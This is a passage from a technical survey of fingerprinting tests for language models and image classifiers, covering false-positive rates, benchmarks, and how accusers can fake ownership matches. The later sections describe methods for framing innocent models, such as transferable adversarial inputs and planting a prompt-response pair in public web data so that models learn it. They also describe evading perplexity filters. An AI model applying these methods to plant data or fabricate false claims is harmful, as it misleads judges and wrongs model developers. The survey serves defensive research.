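*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, a shared collection of models for larger tests. It has 149 instances based on seven models: Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. *SoK* counts a model as derived if it inherits a substantial part of its parameters, and therefore its behavior, from the source. The instances cover 13 techniques, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging, role-playing system prompts and retrieval, which adds outside documents to the prompt. Many instances share the same weights. *SELF* (2025), which presents a method for comparing weights, counts 65 instances in its version of the benchmark, presumably because the other 84 differ only in how someone runs the model.

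LeaFBench contains some hard cases. The two Qwen models share a developer and a tokenizer, and TinyLlama uses Llama 2's tokenizer and architecture. But the benchmark's seven model families form only 21 pairs, and variants of one model tend to give similar answers. Its 149 instances therefore provide much less evidence about false positives than 149 independently trained models would.

*Reading Between the Lines* used LeaFBench to test ZeroPrint, a method that needs only the text a model produces. ZeroPrint takes two ordinary requests to complete a piece of code and makes four altered versions of each by replacing three words with similar ones, such as "Write" with "Book". It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, and a separate model converts the replies into lists of numbers. ZeroPrint then estimates how these lists change when the prompt changes, and uses that pattern as the model's fingerprint.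 A suspect counts as a copy if its fingerprint correlates strongly enough with the source's.

The method measures changes because, according to a theorem, they carry more information about a model's weights than the outputs do. The theorem covers a single artificial neuron with one weight and relies on an approximation, so it only motivates a method that compares whole language models.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, start from a related problem, which is that independently developed models can give similar responses. Their method also alters prompts, by swapping neighboring letters in five words. It then subtracts each model's average change from its individual changes. For K altered prompts, the score is

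τ = (1/K) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄),

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the changes in the two models' replies to prompt i, each scaled to length one, and r̄ and s̄ are their averages. If every model's replies shift in the same direction when a prompt contains typing errors, the subtraction removes that shift. The score then depends on whether the two models respond alike to each particular error.

The table shows how many derived instances several methods detected at a false positive rate of 1%. TRAP is the only one that searches for an unusual prompt. REEF compares the models' internal values.

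| Method | What it needs from the suspect | AUC | Derived instances detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| REEF | Internal values | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| *SELF*, on 65 instances | Weights | 0.986 | 97.9% |

The text-based methods each detected fewer than half of the derived instances. TRAP's AUC is almost the same as ZeroPrint's, but TRAP detected far fewer copies at a 1% false-positive rate, so AUC alone is a poor guide to how a test performs when false accusations must be rare.

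ZeroPrint also reports a partial AUC of 0.683, which covers only false positive rates from 0% to 5%. Under the usual standardization, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so 0.683 is not a detection rate. A test would score 0.683 if it recognized 36.6% of the derived instances with certainty and guessed at random on the rest. Its ordinary AUC would also be 0.683, slightly below ZeroPrint's 0.720. ZeroPrint therefore behaves much like a test that recognizes the closest third of the copies and can barely tell the others from unrelated models. Allowing a false positive rate of up to 5% would catch few additional copies.

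Subtracting the average helps modestly. Han and colleagues detected 40.3% of the derived instances with the subtraction and 33.3% when they compared the same changes without it. The differences between methods are also similar in size to the differences between runs of one method, since Han and colleagues detected 32.0% when they ran ZeroPrint themselves, while the original paper reported 36.6%.

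Han and colleagues chose the 1% limit in these results rather than measuring it. They looked for the highest detection rate that any threshold could achieve while flagging at most 1% of the unrelated pairs in the same data. An owner has to fix the threshold before testing a suspect model, and that threshold may flag more than 1% of unrelated pairs.

Even with an average of 1%, the false positive rate for one family could also be much higher. Han and colleagues compared 13 source models with all 149 instances, which makes 1,937 pairs. If the families were equally large, about 1,660 of these pairs would be unrelated, and a 1% limit would allow 16 false matches. All 16 could come from one source model matching 16 of the roughly 21 instances in a single unrelated family, which would be a false positive rate of about 76% for that family. The papers don't report how the false matches were distributed,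 but similar families, such as the two Qwens, would be obvious ones to check.

### A simple baseline for image classifiers

Benchmarks for image classifiers have a related weakness. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) compared published fingerprints with a very simple test and found that most were no better. They call their test the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, because good classifiers agree when they are right but make different mistakes. The owner shows the suspect model a photograph that the source model misclassifies, and the test flags the suspect as a copy if it gives the same wrong label.

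An exact copy always fails this test. For an independent model, Godinot and colleagues proved a lower limit on the chance of passing. Let α be the source's accuracy, α′ the suspect's, and δ the share of all images on which the two disagree. Wherever they disagree and the source is right, the suspect must be wrong, so such images make up at most 1 − α′ of the total. At least δ − (1 − α′) of all images must therefore be ones that the source gets wrong and the suspect labels differently. Since the source gets 1 − α of the images wrong,

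chance of passing ≥ ( δ − (1 − α′) ) / (1 − α).

If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images, an independent model passes at least half the time when tested on images the owner's model gets wrong. On random photographs, it would pass only 15% of the time. If the models disagree on just 8% of images, the lower bound on the pass rate is negative and guarantees nothing. An owner can't know the disagreement rate δ for every independent model, so the formula doesn't provide a false positive rate for new suspects.

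Taking a majority vote over several photographs helps only if the independent model repeats fewer than half of the source's mistakes. Suppose it repeats each mistake with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. With 11 photographs, the chance that it repeats at least six and is wrongly flagged as a copy is 7.8%. If the probability is 60%, the majority vote raises the chance of a false flag from 60% with one photograph to 75% with 11. The shared wrong answers discussed in the previous section can therefore make this kind of test unreliable.

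Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms. A fingerprint has no random key from which to calculate the chance of a false match, so its owner has to estimate that chance by testing the fingerprint on other models. How far the fingerprint can be trusted therefore depends on which models were used in the test.

They examined two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench (from the inventors of SAC). The table gives the share of copies each method detected at a 5% false positive rate with 100 queries.

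| Kind of copy | IPGuard | Random photographs | SAC | Anna Karenina heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned | 94% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| Distilled from probabilities | 64% | 46% | 81% | 78% |
| Distilled from labels | 12% | 7% | 59% | 46% |
| Distilled with adversarial training | 2% | 6% | 100% | 92% |

Even random photographs were enough to detect every fine-tuned copy. A perfect score on this task doesn't show that a fingerprint is good, because the independent models were too easy to tell from the source. On SACBench, the derived and independent models differed so clearly in how often they repeated the source's mistakes that Godinot and colleagues consider the benchmark especially well suited to SAC. The two groups overlapped much more on ModelReuse. The DeepCore tests support this explanation, since SAC wrongly flagged about half of their harder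 independent models on CIFAR-100.

Using more queries didn't solve the problem either. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC got worse between 100 and 400. Godinot and colleagues suspect that larger sets of images make all models' correlation matrices more alike, which shrinks the gap between copies and independent models.

### Separate data from the same source

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2021, shows what can happen when an independent model is harder to distinguish from a copy. The method tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's private training data, either directly or through a copied model. Classifiers usually place the examples they trained on farther from the decision boundary than new examples. The owner therefore adds noise in random directions to some private training images and some public ones, and counts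 the steps until the suspect's label for each image changes. A small network converts these counts into scores. If the private images score significantly higher than the public ones, the owner concludes that the suspect is stolen.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that the test can also flag a model trained on entirely separate images. They first analyzed a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each example has a part that indicates its class and D random numbers, each with variance σ², that carry no information about the class. Training makes the classifier partly memorize those random numbers.

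1. On an example from its own training data, the memorized noise increases the margin, which is the lead of the right answer, by about Dσ² on average.
2. On a new example, the noise adds nothing on average, so an independent model should have equal margins on the private and public examples.
3. The natural threshold is halfway between, at Dσ²/2.
4. The owner compares only k private examples with k public ones, so the measured difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2mD/k).
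5. The probability that an independent model exceeds the threshold is therefore

false positive rate = 1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable stays below a given value.

With D = 10 and 50,000 training examples, the rate is 49% if the owner uses ten private examples. It falls to 31% with 10,000 examples and 13% with all 50,000, but an owner would hesitate to reveal thousands of private examples to a suspected thief. A larger D would also lower the rate, but it would make the classifier less accurate. Under the paper's assumptions about signal and noise, accuracy could be as high as 99.9% when D is 10, but at most 62% when D is 1,000.

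For neural networks, the proof relies on a generalization bound, which limits how much a network's behavior can differ between its training data and new data from the same distribution. If two networks with the same structure learn from separate samples of one distribution, both must behave similarly on that distribution, so their margins must be similar. By the theorem, their expected margins differ by at most ε with probability at least one half. The experiment is more convincing than the theorem because, for large networks, bounds of this type often give an ε too large to be useful.

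Szyller and colleagues split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two random halves. They trained the owner's model on one half and an independent model with the same architecture on the other. They used CIFAR-10's separate test images as the public data and ran the test with ten private images. The table gives the difference between the private and public scores, averaged over five runs, with the p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance).

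| Model | CIFAR-10 difference | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 difference | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Independent, trained on the public images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The independent model in the second row never saw the owner's images, yet the CIFAR-10 test would have flagged it as a copy with a p-value of one in 100 million. Using more private images, up to 100, made the false result look even more certain. Training the scoring network on more data or making it larger did not fix the error.

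Maini and colleagues missed the problem because their independent model, like the one in the third row, had learned from the same public images that they used to train the scoring network. This made it unusually easy to identify as independent.

The experiment doesn't fully explain the false positive. The independent model had trained on neither the private images nor the public ones, so its margins should have been about equal on both. The two halves of the training set may resemble each other more than they resemble the test set, for example because they contain near-duplicate photographs. Whatever the cause, the p-value measured only whether the score difference was due to chance, not whether stolen data caused it.

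These error rates don't carry over to rare prompts. Dataset inference tests models on inputs much like the training data, where models trained on similar data should behave alike. The argument for rare prompts is that training data has less influence on how models respond to them. But testers can make the same mistake in interpreting the p-value with any fingerprint test. If they find far more matches than random guessing would produce, they have ruled out chance, but they still have to rule out shared data, a shared tokenizer and shared tendencies.

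Independent developers can easily end up with similar data. Szyller and colleagues mention companies that buy synthetic data from the same vendor or model the same phenomenon in a narrow field. The problem is larger for language models, because many of their developers collect text from the same public web pages.

### Choosing the independent models

The most important control is a model with the same training data, architecture and tokenizer as the source but a different random seed. If it gives the expected responses, the fingerprint identifies a way of training models and can't prove that anyone copied the weights. Other controls help to find the cause of a false match:

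| Independent model | Likely cause if it matches |
|---|---|
| Same data, architecture and tokenizer, different seed | Something in the shared training recipe |
| Same tokenizer, different data | The tokenizer |
| Same data, different tokenizer | The data |
| Different base model, same fine-tuning data | Habits learned in fine-tuning |

The last kind matters because the suspected copy is usually a finished chatbot, and similar fine-tuning can make unrelated base models give the same reply to gibberish.

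The IPGuard experiments on image classifiers came close to the first control. For each CIFAR dataset, they included 50 independent models that shared the source's architecture but not its random start. With a threshold above 9%, the test would have flagged none of them. That result would normally limit the false positive rate to 5.8%, but the researchers tuned their method on these same models, so the true rate could be higher. *SeedPrints* tested four small language models that differed only in their seeds. Four models are too few to establish a low error rate, and the test can't work from text alone.

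Testing rare prompts in this way would be expensive, since a limit of 1% requires 299 clean models. Researchers could use fewer models by having each one serve as the source in turn. Twenty models with different seeds would give 380 comparisons, enough to reveal a common problem. However, the comparisons would not be independent, and each source would have only 19 controls, for a limit of about 15%. Adding fine-tuned or quantized versions of the same 20 models would show whether false matches survive such changes, but the tester should still count 20 models because these versions add no new seeds.

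## Can someone manufacture a match?

An accuser can manufacture a match by picking inputs on which independent models will agree. As a crude example, the accuser could register the first eight characters of an empty file's checksum as the prompt and the other 56 as the expected response. Many unrelated models can probably complete that checksum. Error rates measured on honest fingerprints, such as the rates in the previous section, don't cover these deliberate matches.

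### What the judge doesn't check

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, consider disputes between an accuser and a suspect, with a judge who decides. The accuser submits a model, a set of inputs and the expected responses. The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

1. The accuser's model gives enough of the expected responses.
2. The suspect model also gives enough of them.
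3. The model and the fingerprint match a dated record that the accuser published earlier.
4. That record is older than any the suspect has published.

None of these checks covers how the accuser chose the inputs. Passing the second check is evidence of copying only if independent models would fail it, and the judge assumes they would without testing this. Because adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, the accuser can find suitable images without any access to the suspect model, even before that model exists. The accuser can misuse the method for conferrable examples by leaving out the reference models. Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring between models.

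They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tested six of them, all on image classifiers. Four of the six plant a mark in the model or its answers. The other two are conferrable examples and dataset inference. The table shows how an independent model scored on fingerprints made dishonestly. The threshold is halfway between the highest independent-model score and the lowest copy score on honestly made fingerprints.

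| Scheme | CIFAR-10 threshold | Innocent CIFAR-10 model | Amazon threshold | Amazon's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (mislabeled, out-of-distribution images) | 29.0% | 94.3% | 42.4% | 68.4% |
| EWE (mark entangled with normal data) | 32.9% | 69.3% | 2.9% | 68.0% |
| Li (marked images that look ordinary) | 61.5% | 94.3% | 55.5% | 68.4% |
| DAWN (wrong answers to some customers' queries) | 38.5% | 69.3% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
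| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 94.3% | 28.5% | 68.4% |
| Dataset inference | 81.4% | 100% | 14.1% | 99.9% |

The figures are match rates, except for dataset inference, where they are a rescaled difference between private and public images. The innocent CIFAR-10 model had a different architecture from the accuser's and had trained on separate images. Amazon's model, Rekognition, is a commercial service that detects features of faces. Every false claim passed the threshold. With a stricter threshold, set at the lowest score of any copy, false claims still succeeded against four of the six schemes on CIFAR-10 and all six on Rekognition.

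The Rekognition task had only two labels, so any model that made a mistake gave the expected wrong answer. Copies also barely reproduced EWE's mark on this task, so its threshold was very low, which made a false claim easy. For dataset inference, an honest version of the test correctly cleared Rekognition with a score of 0, while the dishonest version gave it 99.9%.

An accuser can manufacture a match with a model less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could beat all six thresholds against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. However, the accuser needs data similar to the suspect model's training data, and this requirement may protect models trained on rare or private data.

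### Fixing the answer in advance

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIT-Print* that an accuser can manufacture a match because most fingerprints compare two models' outputs on whatever inputs the owner submits, without requiring particular outputs. The accuser can therefore use any inputs on which models agree, including very easy ones. The researchers used easy images against three methods that compare patterns of outputs. For ModelDiff, photographs of dogs reduced the distance between the source and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The evidence against the other two methods is weaker, because SAC could hardly separate copies from independent models even before the attack, and under Zest the independent models remained farther from the source than the average copy.

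*FIT-Print* requires the owner to first register a 256-bit target pattern with a third party. In the main experiments, the pattern was a 16-by-16 picture of a file and a pen. The owner then adjusts a set of images until the source model's outputs produce the pattern. In one version, each bit records whether the output for an altered image is similar enough to the output for the original. The test counts how many of a suspect model's bits differ from the pattern.

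If an independent model's bits were as random as coin flips, the probability of at most e errors would be

P = Σ C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over d from 0 to e,

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong. For e = 80 this is just under one in a billion, so the test flags any model with at most 80 wrong bits.

The test recognized all 48 copied, derived and distilled models and flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent ones, though these comparisons involved only four source models. IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% of the same 144 comparisons, and SAC 39.6%. The researchers also simulated a dishonest accuser by including independent models in the search for images. The error rates of other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

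The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to such an accuser, because it assumes random inputs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims. The coin-flip assumption can also fail for an honest owner. In one version of the test where the suspect returned only labels, independent models got 37% of the bits wrong on average, or about 94 out of 256. Coin flips would produce that few errors less than once in 10,000 tries. None of these models crossed the threshold, but they came much closer to it than coin flips would.

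### Misleading a test that reads the weights

Even if a test uses a model's internals, someone can still manufacture a match if the test also depends on inputs. *SELF*, first posted in December 2025, demonstrates this on HuRef, which calculates a model's fingerprint from its weights and an input. The researchers searched for an input that would make Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike, and raised the similarity score from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

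REEF compares models' internal values, and its scores can change greatly with the dataset. The similarity between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B was 0.20 on a set of questions designed to test truthfulness and 0.68 on a set of film reviews. Across seven unrelated models, the scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. An accuser could therefore choose the dataset that gives the highest score. But the models derived from Llama 2 7B in the same paper scored at least 0.93, so a threshold of 0.8, for example, would still have separated them from all seven unrelated models.

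The paper proposes a rival method that uses only the weights, so the researchers had an interest in finding these weaknesses. The HuRef result covers only one pair of models, but it is enough to refute the idea that a high score computed from a model's internals must reflect inherited weights. The rival method has no inputs to manipulate, but a tester who can reach the suspect model only through a chat service can't use it.

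### Committing to a fingerprint

An owner can prove when a fingerprint was chosen, without revealing it, by using a hash function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

Here is an invented example:

1. On March 1, an owner writes a file containing ten prompts, the ten expected responses, the hash of the source model's weights and the rule "four matches out of ten".
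2. The owner publishes the file's hash on a public site that records the date, and keeps the file secret.
3. On June 1, another company releases a model.
4. In September, the owner sends that model the ten prompts and receives six of the expected responses.
5. The owner gives the file to a judge, who calculates its hash, finds that it equals the one published in March, and repeats the queries.

The judge now knows that the owner settled on the prompts and the rule three months before the model came out, so the owner can't have searched for prompts that happen to work on the released model or lowered the threshold after seeing the result. But the judge still doesn't know whether unrelated models would give the same six responses, since a fingerprint made from well-known checksums could pass every step.

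Disclosing the prompts also lets a copier block them, so Tsai and colleagues suggest publishing the hashes of a collection of fingerprints. The owner can then reveal one and keep the rest secret for later disputes. But an accuser could choose to reveal only a fingerprint that happens to match. If an innocent model has a 0.1% chance of matching any one fingerprint, an accuser who has published 1,000 separate hashes has a 63% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the matches are independent. The judge therefore needs to know how many fingerprints the accuser registered.

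Szyller, who worked with Liu on *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, said in a talk about it that secure timestamps were the only defense earlier research offered against malicious accusers. Timestamps need a trusted service to record the dates, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a record.

### Giving the judge some control

The judge can test whether a fingerprint is unique by trying it on independent models that the accuser didn't choose. If it flags them all as copies, the judge rejects it. This check depends on the timestamp, because without one the accuser could wait for the suspect model to appear and then look for inputs that fool it but not the judge's models. The timestamp means the accuser has to find inputs that will fool an unknown future model but not the judge's models, which are also unknown.

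An accuser who can bring many disputes may learn enough about the judge's models to get around them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or making each one expensive. Szyller adds that the judge needs suitable training data, although the cost can be spread over many cases. Few judges could afford to train large language models, so they would probably have to use existing ones, which the accuser can test too. Even if a handful of tests produced no false matches, the false positive rate could still be high, as with RoFL's five unrelated models.

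The judge can instead generate the inputs. For a found fingerprint, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, because the owner only needs to have registered the model beforehand. The accuser then cannot select the inputs, but may still have prepared the model from which the judge generates them. Liu and colleagues raise this danger for another safeguard, a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the fingerprinting method. They say the proof would also have to cover the model's training, which would take an overwhelming amount of computation. Neither safeguard works for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

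Developers can also make their own models harder to frame. When Liu and colleagues gave the innocent CIFAR-10 model adversarial training, its match rate on one kind of dishonest fingerprint fell from 94.3% to 32.5%. The new rate is below the threshold for conferrable examples but above the 29% threshold for Adi's scheme. The model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual training.

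### Letting a hash choose the response

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take the choice of response away from the owner. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner calculates

Hash( this question, all ten questions, all 256 responses )

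and uses the last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, to pick the response from the list. Changing any question changes the hashes for all ten, so nobody can steer a particular question toward the answer that most models would give. The owner then trains the model to give the assigned responses. If an outsider guessed at random, the chance of getting all ten right would be (1/256)¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

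The test itself is much less demanding, since two correct responses out of ten count as proof of ownership. Russinovich and colleagues found that models without the fingerprint gave an assigned response less than once in 1,000 tries. At a rate of exactly 0.001 and with independent questions, the false positive rate is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. An honest owner who draws up one set of questions can rely on a figure like this, subject to the usual doubts about independence. A dishonest one can draw up many sets, check their assigned responses against existing models, and publish only a set that happens to work. After 22,000 sets, the accuser should expect about one success against any given model. Requiring five correct responses would lower the chance for each set to about one in four trillion, and a marked model that answers each question correctly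 90% of the time would still almost always pass.

Chain & Hash can't secure a fingerprint that was found in a model rather than trained into it, because the model's existing reply to a strange prompt will almost never be the one the hash assigns. *FIT-Print* partly avoids this limitation by changing the inputs until an unmodified model produces the registered pattern.

### A fingerprint planted in public data

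Tsai and colleagues describe a false claim that could get past most of these safeguards. The accuser invents a strange prompt and response, publishes their hash, and posts the pair on public web pages. A developer includes those pages in its training data, and the model learns the pair. The accuser then reveals the pair as a fingerprint, and the hash's timestamp is older than the model.

The response is specific to models trained on those pages, so the judge's independent models may well not give it. Assigning responses by hash wouldn't help either, because the accuser could calculate them first and then post them.

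To estimate how much text an accuser would have to plant, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on one such pair until it reliably gave the response. They treat the number of training steps as a lower limit on the number of copies needed, since large models often see each document only once. Longer fingerprints took more steps, but even a 54-token fingerprint took relatively few. They recommend longer fingerprints and strong deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data.

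The advice on length helps only if the judge requires everyone to follow it, because an accuser would otherwise choose a short fingerprint. Deduplication makes the attack harder, but the accuser could vary the text around each copy so that the pages don't look identical. Once the accuser reveals the prompt, an accused developer who kept the training data can search the data for it. Finding the prompt there on public web pages would explain the match without any copying of weights.

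## Do the inputs have to look strange?

An improbable prompt is easy to recognize, so the operator of the suspect model can refuse to answer it. The operator doesn't need to know the fingerprint, because a program can calculate the perplexity of every incoming prompt and refuse those above a limit. A refused query can't produce a matching answer, and the refusal isn't evidence of copying, since a company that didn't copy the model might also refuse gibberish.

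Tsai and colleagues tested such a filter on RoFL's prompts for Llama 2 7B. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of 1,000 ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so 95% of those prompts would pass. The filter rejected every one of the original fingerprints. They then repeated the search with a penalty for strangeness, minimizing

−log p(y | x) + λ · perplexity(x),

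where x is the prompt, y is the expected response and λ sets how much naturalness counts.

| λ | Prompts the filter rejects | Matches on the source model | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 80% | 60% |

If rejections and lost matches are unrelated, about 64% of the prompts at λ = 0.1 would pass the filter and still match after fine-tuning (0.8 × 0.8). At the two higher settings, 54% would, so a small penalty works better than a large one. RoFL requires only one match, so 64% would usually be enough. But all the rates are multiples of 10%, so they probably come from only ten prompts. Tsai and colleagues also don't report how unrelated models respond to the more natural prompts, which may be less specific to the source model.

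An operator who used the filter would also refuse about one in 20 ordinary requests like those in ShareGPT. Still, this weakness of unusual inputs is widely recognized. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which presents a method of planting fingerprints, treats filtering of abnormal inputs as a standard threat and therefore aims for prompts statistically close to natural text.

### Ordinary questions without a common answer

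A fingerprint query can be unusual because the input is improbable or because models have no common answer to it. "Name a random number between 1 and 100" is an ordinary request, but no single number is correct, so each model's answer depends on its own tendencies. The argument for fingerprints requires only that models be free to answer differently, so the input can look ordinary. Work on image classifiers supports this, since unaltered photographs on which models disagreed made better fingerprints than IPGuard's altered images.

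For language models, *Stemma*'s questions with uncommon wrong answers also distinguished a fine-tuned version of a model from an unrelated one. A perplexity filter shouldn't block such questions, but their designer has to find ones that other models answer differently.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

In *KBF* ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for these questions among obscure facts. Like LINEUP, KBF lets a reseller's customers check that they are getting the advertised model. Fang and colleagues wanted questions that resemble ordinary requests, because optimized prompts such as those of RoFL and LLMPrint stand out.

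The method has three stages:

1. The tester asks the genuine model to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs. The tester then asks for each fact again, once at temperature zero and twice at 0.7, and keeps only those for which the answer stays the same. Usually the tester also drops any question that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers in the same way.
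2. The tester puts the remaining questions to the genuine model once more and counts how often it departs from its own recorded answers. From this count the tester calculates p₀, a 99% upper confidence limit on the model's rate of disagreement with itself.
3. The tester puts the questions to the reseller's model. If k of its n usable answers differ from the recorded ones, the tester calculates how probable k or more differences would be at a rate of p₀. A probability below 5% means that the reseller's model is different.

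One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. GPT-5.4's recorded answer is 126 °C, and any answer within three degrees counts as a match. The recorded answer doesn't have to be correct, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time is just as easy to recognize.

The tester had 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3%), which puts the upper limit p₀ at about 4.4%. With 224 usable answers, the test rejects a reseller's model that differs on 16 or more (about 7%). One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 5.4% and passed, while another's differed on 13.4% and failed.

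The questions have to be hard enough that other models answer differently, but not so hard that a model fails to repeat its own answers. Fang and colleagues compared four models on common facts, facts at the edge of their knowledge and facts beyond it. On common facts, other models gave the recorded answer 78% to 96% of the time. At the edge, other models gave it 44% to 79% of the time, while the model that had supplied the answers repeated them 84% to 93% of the time. Beyond the edge, even that model repeated its answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

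In the main experiment, on 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 cases in which a model from the same or a cheaper price tier had replaced the advertised model. It rejected none of the 16 genuine models, nor any of the 28 in a later round that included GPT-6 Astra. It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials on five genuine models with role-playing instructions, added documents or temperatures up to 0.7.

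The test is less reliable when the substitute is a better model than the one advertised. It missed 13 of 85 such cases, 10 of them with GPT-4.1-nano as the advertised model. Many of the recorded answers are correct, so a stronger model gives them too. For the same reason, an independently trained model may agree with the source model on obscure facts without being a copy of it.

### Pushing a multiple-choice answer

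*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds strange prefixes to ordinary exam questions. Its method, TCF, tests whether a suspect model descends from a source model. TCF takes a four-option question from MMLU, records the source's answer and picks as the target the option to which the source assigns the lowest probability. It then uses GCG, the search method behind RoFL, to find a prefix that makes the source choose the target. The fingerprint contains 20 such prompts, and a suspect's score is the share on which it gives the target answer.

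The method measures how completely each prefix changes the source's mind. If an answer has probability q, its log-odds are log(q / (1 − q)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Let L₀ be the target's log-odds on the plain question and L₁ its log-odds with the prefix. The margin is

Γ = the smaller of L₁ and −L₀.

If the prefix raises the target's probability from 2% to 95%, then L₀ is −3.9, L₁ is 2.9 and Γ is 2.9. A large margin requires the target to be very unlikely without the prefix and very likely with it.

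Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the target's log-odds by at most a. A derived model's log-odds are then at least Γ − a. Suppose also that the prefix leaves the target's log-odds in an independent model no more than b above L₀, the source's own value on the plain question. The independent model's log-odds are then at most b − Γ. The derived model is therefore certain to favor the target more strongly if

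2Γ > a + b.

Wu and colleagues get a required margin of about 3.5, using values of a and b (2.97 and 3.98) that covered 90% of the cases they measured. To reach that margin, the prefix would have to raise the target's probability from below 3% to above 97%. Even then the guarantee is weak, because the lower limit for a derived model and the upper limit for an independent one are both about 62%. With a margin of 5, the limits would be 88% and 27%, if a and b stayed the same.

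In practice b grows with the margin. On one of the Qwen models, the strongest prefixes also made independent models choose the target more often, so the gap was widest at an intermediate margin. IPGuard's images have the same trade-off. TCF therefore stops each search as soon as the margin is large enough.

| Source model | Source's own score | Derived models, average | Independent models, average | AUC |
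|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% | 1.00 |

The average AUC is 0.986, compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint, 0.888 for ProFLingo and 0.793 for TRAP. But each AUC was calculated with only 8 to 11 independent models. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had correctly classified all nine independent models for a Qwen source as independent, the false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 28%. For Llama 3, the derived models' average is only 16 percentage points above the independent models' average, or about three prompts out of 20.

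TCF may also detect some distilled models. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on Mistral's answers to 2,472 multiple-choice questions without any prefixes, which raised the model's AUC from 0.31 to 0.88. With only one such student and eight independent controls for Mistral, 0.88 presumably means that the student scored higher than seven of the eight controls. The training questions also had the same form as the fingerprint, which is about the most favorable case for the test.

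A perplexity filter can detect the original TCF prompts because their prefixes contain unnatural fragments. Versions that spread the optimized tokens through the question had lower perplexity than the originals and still had a higher AUC than ZeroPrint, which uses ordinary text.

### One-word answers

Bruckner's one-word prompts are ordinary requests, in four languages, for such things as a random number, a color or the result of a coin flip. When prompted 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57.

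A single answer of 42 identifies nobody, so the test compares how often each answer occurs. If two models give answer i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the distance for that prompt is

½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ).

This formula, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, produced the distances from 0 to 1 mentioned earlier. If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, the distance is about 0.15. The tester averages the distances over all the prompts and, if the average is below a threshold, accepts the claim that the two models are the same.

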